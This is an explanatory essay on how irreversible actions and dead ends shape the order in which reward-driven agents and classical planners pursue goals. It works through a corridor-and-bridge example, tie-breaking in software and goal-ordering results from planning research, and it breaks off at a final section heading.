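# When an early irreversible choice puts a later goal out of reach: resource gathering and the order of actions in reward-driven agents

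## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Getting one thing sometimes makes it impossible to get another. Suppose someone moving out of a rented flat has to collect a lamp from the living room and a deposit from the landlord, who pays it in exchange for the keys. They can get both by collecting the lamp first, but if they hand over the keys first, they can't get back in for the lamp. The two may matter equally, and comparing what they are worth doesn't settle the order. The lamp has to come first because collecting the deposit ends access to the flat.

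Artificial agents face the same problem in reinforcement learning, a class of methods for tasks that call for a sequence of decisions (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). An agent interacts with an environment and receives a reward as it acts, a number that its designer uses to express what it should achieve. An agent that gathers resources for reward can take one resource in a way that permanently blocks access to another. Whether it does so depends on the reward, how far ahead the agent looks and what it has learned about its surroundings. Researchers have mostly studied these separately, under names such as dead ends, traps and side effects.

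### States, rewards and returns

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which comes from optimal control theory. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action (the transitions), a reward function and a discount factor. At each step, the agent observes the state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward.

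A state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. For the flat, that means where the person is standing, who has the keys and where the lamp is. If the state included only the person's position, standing in the hallway with the keys and standing there without them would be the same state, and no rule based on the state could treat them differently.

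The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after the next reward counts for about 0.35. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

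A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Once there is a policy, every action in every state has a value:

qπ(s, a) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

This is the expected return (E stands for the expected value, an average over chance) if the agent is in state s, takes action a, and then follows policy π. The value of a state is the expected return when the policy also chooses the first action. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

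Two actions are tied when they have the same value and no other action has a higher one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the choice between tied actions as irrelevant, so the agent can choose in any way, including by a coin toss. *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) adds that breaking ties at random, with every possible set of probabilities, generates all the optimal policies. Maximising reward therefore doesn't determine which of the tied actions the agent takes.

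Two first moves can have different values even when their rewards are equal. Suppose the lamp and the deposit each give a reward of 1, and the reward function doesn't specify an order. Fetching the lamp first lets the agent collect both rewards, while going to the deposit first lets it collect only one. Fetching the lamp first therefore has the higher value unless γ is very low or the lamp is very far away. A tie requires more symmetry. For example, both items might stay reachable whichever the agent takes first, with equally long trips, in which case the choice is harmless. Or each item might block the other, so that the agent can only ever have one. A reward-maximising agent may then take either, and any preference the designer left out of the reward has no effect on which it takes.

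### What the agent can still reach

A state or goal is reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it from the agent's current state. When outcomes are partly random, reachability is a matter of degree. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the reachability of a state as the value of the best policy for an agent that receives a reward of 1 for arriving there and nothing for anything else. Without discounting, this value is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching the state. Discounting also gives lower reachability to states that take longer to reach.

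An irreversible action is one after which the agent can no longer return to the earlier state. Whether an action is irreversible depends on what the state includes; if it includes a clock, every action is irreversible. A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal in question. Research on automated planning uses nearly the same definition. *A Planning Compilation to Reason about Goal Achievement at Planning Time* (2025) defines a dead end as any non-goal state from which no goal state is reachable. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) applies the term only to states the agent can reach, and calls reachable states that are neither goals nor dead ends "alive".

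The words "in question" matter when there are two goals. Someone who has given up the keys and collected the deposit while the lamp is still in the flat has achieved one goal but is in a dead end for the other. Not every irreversible action leads to a dead end. Handing over the keys after taking the lamp out of the flat is just as irreversible, but it doesn't put either goal out of reach.

An agent can also be in a dead end long before anything visibly goes wrong. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) studies intensive care, where a dead end is a condition in which the patient will die whatever the doctors do next. The paper's toy example is a grid with "life gates" and "death gates". From a dead-end cell, the agent may wander for a random number of steps before it reaches a death gate, and it must keep choosing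 actions even though none of them can save it.

To find such states, they set an artificial reward of −1 for the bad outcome and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. Under the best possible policy, a state's value is then −1 if and only if it is a dead end. An action's value, without its minus sign, is the lowest probability of the bad outcome that the agent can still achieve after taking it. Applied to the records of patients with sepsis, the method indicated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients had reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. These are estimates from past records, and nobody could test the alternatives.

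Irreversible actions, such as eating a meal, are not necessarily bad. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette with one that breaks a vase because it stood on the shortest path across a room. Neither can undo what it did, but the second could have walked around the vase. Some tasks even require irreversible steps. In a game described in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent has to find a sword and a shield before it approaches a monster. It cannot drop either item after picking it up, so it can never return to a state without that item. An agent that refused all irreversible actions could not collect the equipment it needs.

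In the opposite case, the agent can undo an action, but at a cost. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, give the example of a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Undoing an addition to the cart costs 1. Undoing an order means getting back to the point where the item is in the cart, unbought. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item again and adds it again, for a total of 3. If it has shipped, the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling, and the total is 12. That total assumes the item doesn't sell out while the agent is adding it. If it does, the agent has to search again, and this can happen any number of times, so the order is reversible but the cost of reversing it has no upper bound. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that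 an agent may need human approval for an action when no acceptable bound on the cost of undoing it is guaranteed.

For an agent that maximises return, the difference between "costly to undo" and "impossible to undo" is less sharp than the definitions imply. If the reward function subtracts the cost of each action, the cost of undoing an earlier action lowers that action's value. If the landlord lends the keys back for a small fee, fetching the deposit first is only a minor mistake. If the fee is more than the lamp is worth, the agent will leave the lamp behind, just as it would if it couldn't get the keys back at all.

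### When maximising return settles the order, and when it doesn't

In the ideal case, an agent needs no special machinery to get the order right. Suppose it knows exactly how its world works, has a reward that covers both the lamp and the deposit, and gives enough weight to later rewards. It then already assigns a lower value to handing over the keys early, because doing so means losing the lamp. As *Finite Markov Decision Processes* puts it, the optimal value "already takes into account the reward consequences of all possible future behavior". The agent only has to choose the available action with the highest value. This works just as well for a forced ordering, where goal A must be achieved before or together with goal B because achieving B first puts A out of reach.

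But that ideal case is rare, so real agents approximate. According to the same chapter, an exact solution requires accurate knowledge of the transitions, enough computing power, and states that include everything relevant. Backgammon meets the first and last of these conditions, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and the chapter estimates that the fastest computers of its time would need thousands of years to solve it exactly.

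An agent's ordering of actions can go wrong in four places. The visible result is the same each time (the agent has the deposit and no lamp), but the remedies have little in common. For example, raising the discount factor does nothing for a goal that the reward leaves out, and even a perfect reward won't help an agent that doesn't know the door locks.

The simplest failure is that an agent gives later rewards too little weight. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with an exercise in which an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. Left gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing on the way back, while right gives nothing immediately and 2 on the way back. Per round trip, left is worth 1 and right is worth 2γ, where γ is the discount factor. Right is better at γ = 0.9 (1.8 against 1), left is better at γ = 0, and the two tie at γ = 0.5. Because the agent chooses again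 on every trip, it loses little from a poor choice. If going left also closed the way to the right permanently, an agent with a low γ would still go left, and that choice would be optimal for its discounted return. An agent that searches only a few steps ahead can make the same choice even with a γ close to 1, if the reward it gives up lies beyond the last step it examines.

The later goal may also be missing from what the agent maximises. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might learn to take them and still lose the game. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an environment that rewards the agent only for reaching a goal cell quickly, where the quickest route pushes a box into a corner and leaves it stuck there. Splitting a task into subgoals can have the same effect, even when the reward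 for the whole task is right. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "myopic" for methods that pursue the next subgoal without regard to what must follow. If doors lock behind the agent, an agent following such a method may enter a room that contains its current target but not the next one.

In other cases nobody has told the agent about the later goal yet. A tenant hands over the keys and hears a week later that the lamp belonged to a friend, who wants it back. If an agent expects to receive a goal later, it has a reason to prepare. The LessWrong post *resource gathering and precorriged agents* describes an agent that currently has no motivations but accumulates resources for when it learns what to do. Such an agent still has to judge which options to keep open without knowing what it will need. If an agent doesn't expect a new goal, giving up the keys doesn't lower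 its expected return.

Finally, the agent may not know which actions are irreversible. An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that a door locks only by locking it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls such situations traps and shows that they limit learning. Learning is usually measured by regret, which is how much reward the agent loses compared with the best policy. A successful learner's regret grows more and more slowly. But when there may be a trap and the agent doesn't know the transitions beforehand, one can construct two environments such that every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of them. Algorithms that explore at random do even worse, since they eventually enter every trap they come across. More experience can't fix this, because the agent has to enter a trap to learn about it. That is why both this work and *Safe Learning Under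 Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) let the agent turn to someone who already knows about the traps.

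## Two resources and one bridge: a worked example

An agent stands in a corridor. Resource A lies one step to its left, and resource B lies three steps to its right, across a bridge. Picking up A makes the bridge collapse, and there is no other way across. Picking up B leaves the bridge standing, so the agent can walk back and reach A in four more steps. Each resource gives a reward of 1, nothing else gives any reward, and the agent knows all of this. The example has the same structure as the lamp and the deposit, except that the item that cuts off the other is now also the closer one.

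The corridor is invented, but *Learning Hidden Subgoals under Temporal Ordering Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar task, in which an agent with limited power has to fetch a diamond from across a river. It must first go to a charger and then pick up a wheel or a board to cross with. If it picks up the wheel or board before charging, it can't finish in the required number of steps. In the corridor, the wrong order removes the route instead, which makes the arithmetic shorter.

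### What each order is worth

A reward at step k adds γᵏ⁻¹ times its value to the return, where γ is the discount factor. If the agent takes A first, it gets 1 at step 1 and nothing afterwards, so the return is 1 for any γ. If it takes B first, it gets 1 at step 3 and another 1 at step 7, so the return is γ² + γ⁶.

| Discount factor γ | A first | B first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.61 | A first |
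| 0.8 | 1 | 0.90 | A first |
| 0.826 | 1 | 1.00 | about equal |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.34 | B first |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.64 | B first |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | B first |

An agent can get the same numbers by working backwards, without comparing whole plans. Just after it picks up B, it is four steps from A, so that state is worth γ³. Picking up B is therefore worth 1 + γ·γ³, or 1.66 at γ = 0.9. Of this, 1 is the reward for B and 0.66 is the value of access to A at that point. Each of the two earlier steps multiplies the total by 0.9, which gives 1.49 and then 1.34 at the start. Stepping left is worth 1, so the agent goes right.

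At γ = 0.8 the agent takes A and permanently loses B, which is the correct choice by the measure its designer gave it. Murphy points out that the designer chooses γ, just as they design the reward, and must choose it to reflect the behaviour they want. A γ of 0.8 is therefore the wrong setting for a designer who wants the agent to collect both resources.

The discount factor matters here only because A is closer. Suppose A is *a* steps away and B is *b* steps away. Then B first has the higher return whenever

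γᵇ⁻ᵃ + γ²ᵇ > 1.

If the distances are equal, the first term is 1 and going to B first is better for any γ above zero, because the agent gets its first reward just as soon and a second one later. If A is one step away and γ is 0.9, going to B first is still slightly better when B is five steps away (1.005 against 1). If B is six steps away, going to A first is better (0.87 against 1), so adding one square to the corridor reverses the order even though the value of each resource is unchanged.

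A short search has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9, an agent that looks six steps ahead finds B at step 3, worth 0.81, but not the trip back to A, which ends at step 7, so it takes A. With one more step of search, it would go to B first. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses the word "greedy" for procedures like this, which choose on local considerations and ignore that a choice may "prevent future access to even better alternatives". If the six-step agent doesn't discount, it finds a reward of 1 in each direction and has no reason to prefer either.

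### An exact tie

That last tie comes from a search that stops too soon, but a tie can also be correct. If we move the resources so that each is two steps from the start, and give a reward of 1 only for the first one the agent takes, both choices are worth γ. They are tied for every discount factor, and searching further doesn't break the tie because there is no later reward to find.

Discounting breaks some ties, but not the one in the corridor, where both paths are equally short. Murphy describes a one-dimensional grid with a reward at one end. An agent that doesn't discount has no reason to prefer either direction, since it can reach the goal eventually either way. Discounting makes it favour the shortest path.

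An agent that chooses at random takes A half the time. If someone then asks for the other resource, an agent that took B can fetch A in four steps, but an agent that took A cannot fetch B. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes the choice between tied actions as irrelevant to the return, but it matters to a person who later wants something the return leaves out.

The tie disappears once the reward includes the later request. Let p be the probability that, right after the first pick-up, someone asks for the other resource and pays 1 for it. The agent takes B at step 2 and can deliver A at step 6, so the two choices are worth:

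A first: γ

B first: γ + p·γ⁵

B is ahead by p·γ⁵, so the agent favors B even if it thinks a request is unlikely, as long as p is above zero. At γ = 0.9, a 1% chance of a request gives B an advantage of about 0.006. If the request comes much later, the advantage shrinks but stays above zero.

Any advantage is enough to decide the choice for an agent that computes exact values, but an agent that estimates values from experience may not detect one this small. If requests come once in a thousand attempts, B's advantage is about 0.0006, and an error larger than that in either estimate can hide or reverse it.

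A designer could also add a small bonus for picking up B. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) studies a principal who steers an agent by adding bonuses to its reward. Its main analysis assumes that an indifferent agent chooses whatever suits the principal best. To drop that assumption, the paper proves that an arbitrarily small extra bonus can make the principal's preferred policy the only optimal one, provided that the agent can never return to an earlier state. In the corridor, an extra 0.001 for picking up B would be enough. But the designer has to know in advance that B should come first, and the bonus encodes the wrong reason, that B is worth more than A. If someone later builds a second bridge, so that the order no longer matters, the agent will still prefer B.

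A second criterion that applies only when the first gives a tie is closer to the real reason. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) defines such a rule as an example in its discussion of preferences that expected reward can't express. In the corridor, the first criterion would be the return, and the second could be how many resources the agent can still reach. Adding a fixed bonus to the reward doesn't reproduce this rule in general, because a bonus of any size outweighs a small enough difference in the first criterion. In a problem as small as the corridor, though, a small enough bonus has the same effect. Penalties for making states unreachable also discourage losing access, but they are subtracted from the reward itself, so they can also change choices between options that weren't tied.

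There is also a general reason to take B first when nobody knows what the later reward will be. The agent can end up with only A, only B, or both. Taking A first allows only the first of these outcomes, while taking B first allows the other two. If the three outcomes have different values and we ignore discounting, there are six ways to rank them, and taking A first is better only in the two where having only A ranks highest. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves a result of this kind for a much wider class of problems. When one action leaves the agent with strictly more choices, every reward function that favours the narrower action has a counterpart, made by swapping rewards between states, that favours the wider one. The wider action is therefore optimal for most reward functions.

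"Most" here refers to a count of possible reward functions, without weighting them by how likely anyone is to use them. The broader tendency also has exceptions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which going for the position with the most power is a detour for most reward functions. That position is roughly the one from which an agent does best on average across many possible rewards. Still, the argument gives an agent with tied values a sensible default, unlike a coin toss.

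### Paying only for both

If the designer wants the agent to have both resources, the reward can be 1 when the agent holds A and B together and 0 before that. In the original corridor, with A one step away and B three, taking A first is now worth 0. Taking B first is worth γ⁶, which is 0.53 at γ = 0.9 and 0.26 at γ = 0.8. Taking B first is better at every discount factor above zero, so the preference no longer reverses near γ = 0.826. The tie in the corridor with equal distances also disappears, because taking B first is worth γ⁵ there and taking A first is worth 0.

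This reward fixes the order, though its definition includes neither the order nor the bridge. The designer only has to know that both resources are needed. But the agent gets no sign of progress along the way. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) discusses tasks in which the agent must complete several subtasks and gets a reward only at the end. It reports that Ocana and colleagues, in 2023, listed such subtasks among the features that make learning harder for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. Their example is an agent that has to learn to swim and to climb, and may forget how to swim while learning to climb. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* adds that they gave no evidence for why these subtasks hurt learning.

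Unlike in their example, the order matters in the task with the charger, and the agent learns only at the end of each attempt whether it succeeded. *Learning Hidden Subgoals under Temporal Ordering Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method that finds subgoal states one at a time, using contrastive learning (learning from comparisons between examples), and assembles them into a tree that shows which must come before which. For the corridor, the tree would have a single branch, with B before A.

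### How software breaks a tie

Agents often settle ties by some method other than choosing at random. Programs usually find the best action with a function called argmax, which returns the position of the largest number in a list. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, *torch.argmax* returns the first position if several numbers are equally large. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, does the same, and the Consortium for Python Data API Standards, in *argmax*, prescribes this behaviour for libraries that follow its standard. In the tied corridor, an agent built this way always takes A if the programmer listed "left" before "right", and always takes B otherwise.

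People can easily mistake the result of a tie-break for a preference. In *State-Action value fails to find optimal policy*, a thread on the forum of the course provider DeepLearning.AI, the user dmokran placed a reward of 100 at each end of a corridor and gave every step a 50% chance of going the wrong way. The program's optimal policy was always to go left, whatever the discount factor, and dmokran suspected a bug. Another user replied that the two directions were equally good and that the code considered left first. With a 50% chance of a misstep, "left" and "right" do the same thing in every square, so they are equally good at any discount factor.

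The tie-breaking rule can also change without any change to the agent. In the forum thread *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of PyTorch 1.6.0 got the last of four equal values instead of the first. The person who replied recalled that later versions had fixed this. With "left" listed first, an agent in the tied corridor would have taken B before the update and A after it. Hardware could also matter. In an older thread, *Function torch.max() return indices inconsistency between cup and gpu*, the PyTorch function broke ties differently on a processor and on a graphics card, and the person who replied said both results were correct. The documentation for an earlier version of MindSpore, another machine-learning framework, doesn't guarantee that a tie returns the first position on Ascend chips.

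Theorists also need a tie-breaking rule if their agent is to have one definite policy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) numbers all the possible probability distributions over outcomes, and numbers the policies too. Among tied policies, its agent picks the one whose distribution has the lowest number. If several policies lead to that distribution, it picks the policy with the lowest number. The numbering is arbitrary, so, like the order of a programmer's list, it gives the agent no reason to save the bridge.

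Random tie-breaking takes extra code. *Frozenlake benchmark*, Pierré's tutorial on a small grid game, collects all the actions whose value equals the maximum and draws one at random. According to a comment in an earlier version of the code, argmax would otherwise always take the first one. For a single agent that chooses once, neither method is safer. Over many agents or runs, random choice makes about half the later requests fail, while a fixed order makes either all of them fail or none. With a fixed order, a designer who tests the agent and sees it take B may wrongly conclude that it has learned to protect the bridge.

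### What the state has to record

The calculations so far assume that the agent can tell an intact bridge from a collapsed one. Suppose instead that the state contains only the agent's position, with the original distances, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each resource. To collect both resources, the agent has to step right from the starting square on the way out and left from the same square on the way back. A policy that fixes one move for each position can't do that. If the policy moves right at the start, the agent gets only B, for a return of 0.81, and if it moves left, the agent gets only A, for a return of 1.

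So the best fixed policy is to take A first, and the agent gives up a return of 1.34. Raising γ wouldn't help, since even with no discounting, each fixed policy collects one resource.

In this corridor, the state needs only one added yes-or-no entry for each resource, showing whether the agent has taken it. The bridge is down exactly when the agent has taken A, so the entry for A also shows whether the bridge is down. If the bridge could also collapse in a storm or be repaired, the state would need a separate entry for it.

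### Why a learner may seldom try B first

An agent that doesn't know the values at first has to learn them by trial and error, and A's closeness matters again. Pierré's tutorial uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one estimate for every action in every state, all starting at zero. After each step, the agent moves the estimate for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate in the new state.

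In the tutorial, the agent chooses actions by the ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule, taking a random action a fraction ε of the time and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Pierré sets ε to 0.1 and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves an estimate, to 0.8.

Suppose this learner is in the original corridor, with a reward of 1 for each resource, and the bridge is rebuilt before every attempt. While all its estimates are zero, it moves at random. Since A is one step away and B is three, it reaches A first with probability 3/4. When it does, its estimate for stepping left from the start rises to 0.8, while its estimate for stepping right is still zero. From then on, it steps left from the start 95% of the time, because it follows its estimates 90% of the time and goes left in half of the 10% when it moves at random.

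The learner is most likely to find B early, before it has learned to turn back from the squares in between. Once its estimates favor moving toward A from every one of those squares, it can reach B only through a run of random moves against those estimates. The probability of reaching B before A is then 1 in 7,240 per attempt. Pierré runs the learner for 2,000 attempts, which would give a learner in this condition about a 24% chance of reaching B first at least once.

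One visit to B isn't enough, because the first pickup raises only the estimate for the final step. On later visits, the value passes back one square at a time until it reaches the estimate for stepping right from the start. The agent also has to discover that A is still available after B, because without the reward from A, going right is worth only 0.81.

Pierré's results are consistent with this, though the game has no bridge. On larger maps, the agent visited squares far from the start less often. It also seemed to collect more reward on a 9-by-9 map than on a 7-by-7 one, which Pierré takes as a possible sign that it hadn't found the best policy on the smaller map.

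A common remedy is to explore more at the beginning, with ε starting high and falling as the agent learns, as the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* explains. In the corridor, the chance that at least one of 20 entirely random attempts reaches B first is more than 99%. But the chance for each attempt falls as the bridge gets longer, to 1 in 21 when A is still one step away and B is twenty. This remedy also depends on rebuilding the bridge for each attempt.

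When only collecting both resources is rewarded, taking A first earns nothing, so this learner's estimates never start to favour moving towards A. If it breaks ties at random, it keeps wandering, and in a quarter of its attempts it reaches B first and then finds A. In a corridor this short, it therefore learns more easily from a reward for collecting both than from a reward for each resource. If it uses argmax with "left" listed first, it steps left 95% of the time from the outset, because all the estimates are zero. Until it first gets a reward, it has the same 1 in 7,240 chance of success per attempt. Pierré notes that an agent that never gets a reward has nothing to pass back through its estimates and learns nothing. The tie-breaking rule can therefore decide whether the agent ever finds the best achievable return, even though it doesn't change what that return is.

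### The Resource Gathering benchmark

A well-known test problem looks much like the corridor but is difficult for a different reason. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) introduced a grid with a home square, two resources and two enemy squares. The agent moves in four directions, can carry both resources at once, and gets a reward for each one it brings home. Each time it steps on an enemy square, it has a 10% chance of being attacked. An attack gives the agent a penalty, sends it home and takes everything it is carrying. The discount factor is 0.9.

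Neither resource blocks the other. The problem is hard because the reward has three parts, one for attacks and one for each resource, and the best route depends on how much weight each part gets. Barrett and Narayanan found six policies that are optimal for some set of weights. Two of them collect both resources, one passing through both enemy squares and the other through only one. Three collect only the first resource, crossing an enemy square twice, once and not at all, respectively. The last goes straight to the second resource and avoids the enemies. Their algorithm finds all six together. For each action in each state, it keeps every combination of expected rewards that is best under some weights, whereas ordinary methods keep a single number.

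The smaller example that opens their paper is closer to the bridge example. A guinea pig runs through a maze to one of four stashes of food, and the experimenter takes it out after it has eaten, so each choice rules out the other three. The first stash holds 1 unit of hay, the second holds 1 unit of carrot, the third holds 0.6 of each, and the fourth holds 0.7 hay and 0.4 carrot. A guinea pig that likes both foods equally values the four at 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.55, and goes to the third. If the maze had only the first two stashes, they would tie exactly, and its preferences wouldn't determine where it goes. Either choice would still rule out the other, whereas in the tied corridor one choice keeps the other available, so a coin toss there can do avoidable harm.

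The version of the benchmark now in use, the Farama Foundation's *Resource-Gathering*, has slightly different rules. The resources are gold and a diamond, and the episode ends when the agent returns home or an enemy kills it. The agent observes its two coordinates and whether it has each resource. Those four numbers are enough because picking up a resource doesn't change the map. An agent that returns home with only the gold can no longer get the diamond in that episode, but it can collect the two in either order before returning.

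An agent trained with Barrett and Narayanan's method can switch to a new optimal policy without retraining when the weights change. In the corridor, this would help an agent whose instructions change from A to B while it is still at the start. Once it has taken A, no set of weights gives it a policy that reaches B.

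## Goals that can be achieved in only one order: automated planning

A learning agent has to find out by trial that taking A brings down the bridge. In automated planning, a program called a planner gets a complete description of the initial state, the goals and the available actions. It has to find a plan, a sequence of actions that makes all the goals true. Classical planning has no reward or discounting, so a plan that reaches only one of two goals isn't a solution. The hard part is finding the right order when there are far too many states to list.

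### Actions as lists of facts

Many planners use some version of a notation that comes from STRIPS, a problem solver that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971. A state is a set of facts, and anything outside the set is false. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true before the agent can take it), a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. The flat with the lamp and the deposit needs only two actions:

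| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lamp | has keys | has lamp | nothing |
| Return the keys | has keys | has deposit | has keys |

The initial state is {has keys}, and the goals are "has lamp" and "has deposit". Taking the lamp leads to {has keys, has lamp}, and returning the keys then leads to {has lamp, has deposit}, which contains both goals. Returning the keys first leads to {has deposit}, which is a dead end because both actions need the keys and neither adds them.

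In this notation, preconditions and goals can only require facts to be true, so an action can put a goal out of reach only through its delete list.

### A wrong order that the agent can put right

The best-known ordering problem in planning is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman discussed in 1973. Block C is on block A, and block B is next to them on the table. The goals are to have A on B and B on C. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. It can achieve both goals in three moves by putting C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

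Early planners worked on one goal at a time, and Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, traces what happens when STRIPS does this. If STRIPS starts with the goal "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A onto B. To reach the second goal, "B on C", it has to take A off again before it can move B onto C. This undoes the first goal, so it puts A back onto B, for a total of five moves.

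Starting with "B on C" is worse. The planner puts B on C, which leaves A at the bottom of a stack of three. It then has to take off B and C to free A, which undoes the first goal. Next it puts A on B, takes A off again, puts B on C and puts A back on B, making seven moves in all.

Sussman's program, HACKER, uses a mechanism called protection, which records achieved goals and detects any action that undoes one. On this problem, it detects a violation and reverses the order of the goals, which leads to another violation. It then allows the violation and ends up with the same plan as STRIPS. Tate's program INTERPLAN instead moves "clear A" to the front, because clearing A undoes "B on C". It then finds the three-move plan, which starts on one goal, completes the other, and returns to the first.

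The poor plans waste moves, but the agent can always move a block back, so nothing is lost for good. Tate also mentions swapping the values of two registers (storage cells) in a computer, where a mistake can be permanent. Copying one register into the other overwrites a value, and no later action can restore it unless another copy exists.

### Forced and reasonable orderings

*On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (Koehler and Hoffmann, 2011) defines these two kinds of trouble separately. Let A and B be two goals, and let s(A,¬B) be any reachable state in which B is false and the last action made A true. O is the set of all actions, and Oₐ is the set of actions that don't delete A. Result(s, P) is the state that plan P leads to from state s.

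Forced: B ≤ᶠ A if, for every s(A,¬B), no plan P using actions from O gives B ∈ Result(s(A,¬B), P).

Reasonable: B ≤ʳ A if, for every s(A,¬B), no plan P using actions from Oₐ gives B ∈ Result(s(A,¬B), P).

The ordering of B before A is forced if the agent can never reach B after achieving A first. It is reasonable if the agent, having achieved A first, can't reach B without at least temporarily destroying A. Every forced ordering is also reasonable, because an agent that can't reach B using all its actions also can't reach it using only those that leave A intact.

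The bridge example is a forced ordering, B ≤ᶠ A, because the bridge is down in every state where the agent has A but not B. The lamp and deposit example is also a forced ordering. In the Sussman anomaly, the ordering is only reasonable. "B on C" should come before "A on B" because once A is on B, the agent has to take A off to move B.

But knowing this order isn't enough to find the three-move plan. A planner that achieves "B on C" as quickly as possible puts B onto C while C is still on A, and needs five moves in total. The definitions cover the order of the goals but not how the agent achieves the first one.

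In the register example, the same gap can make the swap impossible. Suppose there is a spare register. If the program first saves a value there, it can fill the other two registers in either order, so the goals have no forced ordering. But the program has to save a value first, which isn't one of the goals, because if it starts by overwriting an unsaved value, it can never complete the swap.

### Testing the order is as hard as planning

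Koehler and Hoffmann prove that deciding whether either kind of ordering holds is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. No known method solves a PSPACE-hard problem in polynomial time.

The proof turns an arbitrary planning problem into a question about order. It adds three new facts, A, B and C, and starts with only C true. One new action replaces C with A. Another replaces A with the initial state of the original problem. A third adds B once all the original goals are true. There is only one way to achieve A, and from there the agent can reach B exactly when the original problem is solvable. So B ≤ᶠ A holds exactly when the original problem is unsolvable. A general test for forced orderings would therefore determine whether any planning problem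 is solvable, a problem known to be PSPACE-hard.

For reasonable orderings, A has to stay true throughout, so the proof adds a fourth fact, which the second action deletes instead of A.

In the worst case, determining whether B must come before A is as hard as solving the whole problem, so a planner gains nothing by doing it first. For the flat, however, checking the two delete lists is enough to determine the order.

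### Goal agendas

Koehler and Hoffmann therefore use a test that runs in polynomial time but can miss orderings. To check whether goal B should come before goal A, the planner collects the facts that can never be true together with A and discards all actions that delete A. If every remaining action that adds B needs one of those facts, B comes first. In the Sussman anomaly, the agent can't hold block B while block A is on it, but it has to hold block B to stack it on block C, so "B on C" comes before "A on B". Any ordering that passes this test is reasonable in the sense defined above.

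The planner then sorts the goals into a sequence of sets called a goal agenda. It finds a plan for the first set, then plans from the resulting state for the first and second sets together, and keeps adding the next set until it has included them all. Each new plan can undo an earlier goal, but has to restore it by the end.

They tried this in a planner called IPP, using a faster version of the test that only estimates which facts are impossible. It starts with the facts that every action achieving A deletes, then drops those that other actions seem able to restore without undoing A. Of the 48 domains, 10 had orderings to find. The table shows some of the running times.

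| Problem | IPP alone | IPP with agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 10 blocks, seven robot arms | 47 s | 14 s |
| 11 blocks | 26.7 s | 0.86 s |
| 19 blocks | ran out of memory | 11.6 s |
| Tower of Hanoi, 7 discs | 69 s | 2,340 s |

In the problem with seven robot arms, the number of actions IPP tried during its search fell from 52,893 to 70. Plans sometimes got longer, as with the 11 blocks, which took 22 actions instead of 18, because IPP put blocks in the way of later goals. Koehler and Hoffmann couldn't explain the slowdown on the Tower of Hanoi. A different planner, UCPOP, solved the three-disc version about 30 times faster when they gave it the same subproblems.

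A goal agenda is risky when actions are irreversible, because each round starts where the last one ended and the planner never reconsiders earlier rounds. Koehler and Hoffmann prove that a planner that always finds a plan if there is one will still do so with an agenda, as long as the problem has no dead ends. If it does have dead ends, a wrong ordering can make the planner fail on a solvable problem. Missing an ordering is harmless, because the planner then works on both goals together.

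In an example with four actions, one action achieves B and deletes a fact D. The other three form a chain in which D allows E, E allows F, and F allows A. The fast test wrongly puts B first, so the planner achieves B immediately, deletes D and can no longer reach A.

A does not have a forced ordering before B in this example under Koehler and Hoffmann's own definition, although they say it does. If the agent uses D to get E and only then achieves B, it can still go on to F and A. As with the registers, a single step has to come first, and an order of goals can't express that.

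### Why the benchmarks had no forced orderings

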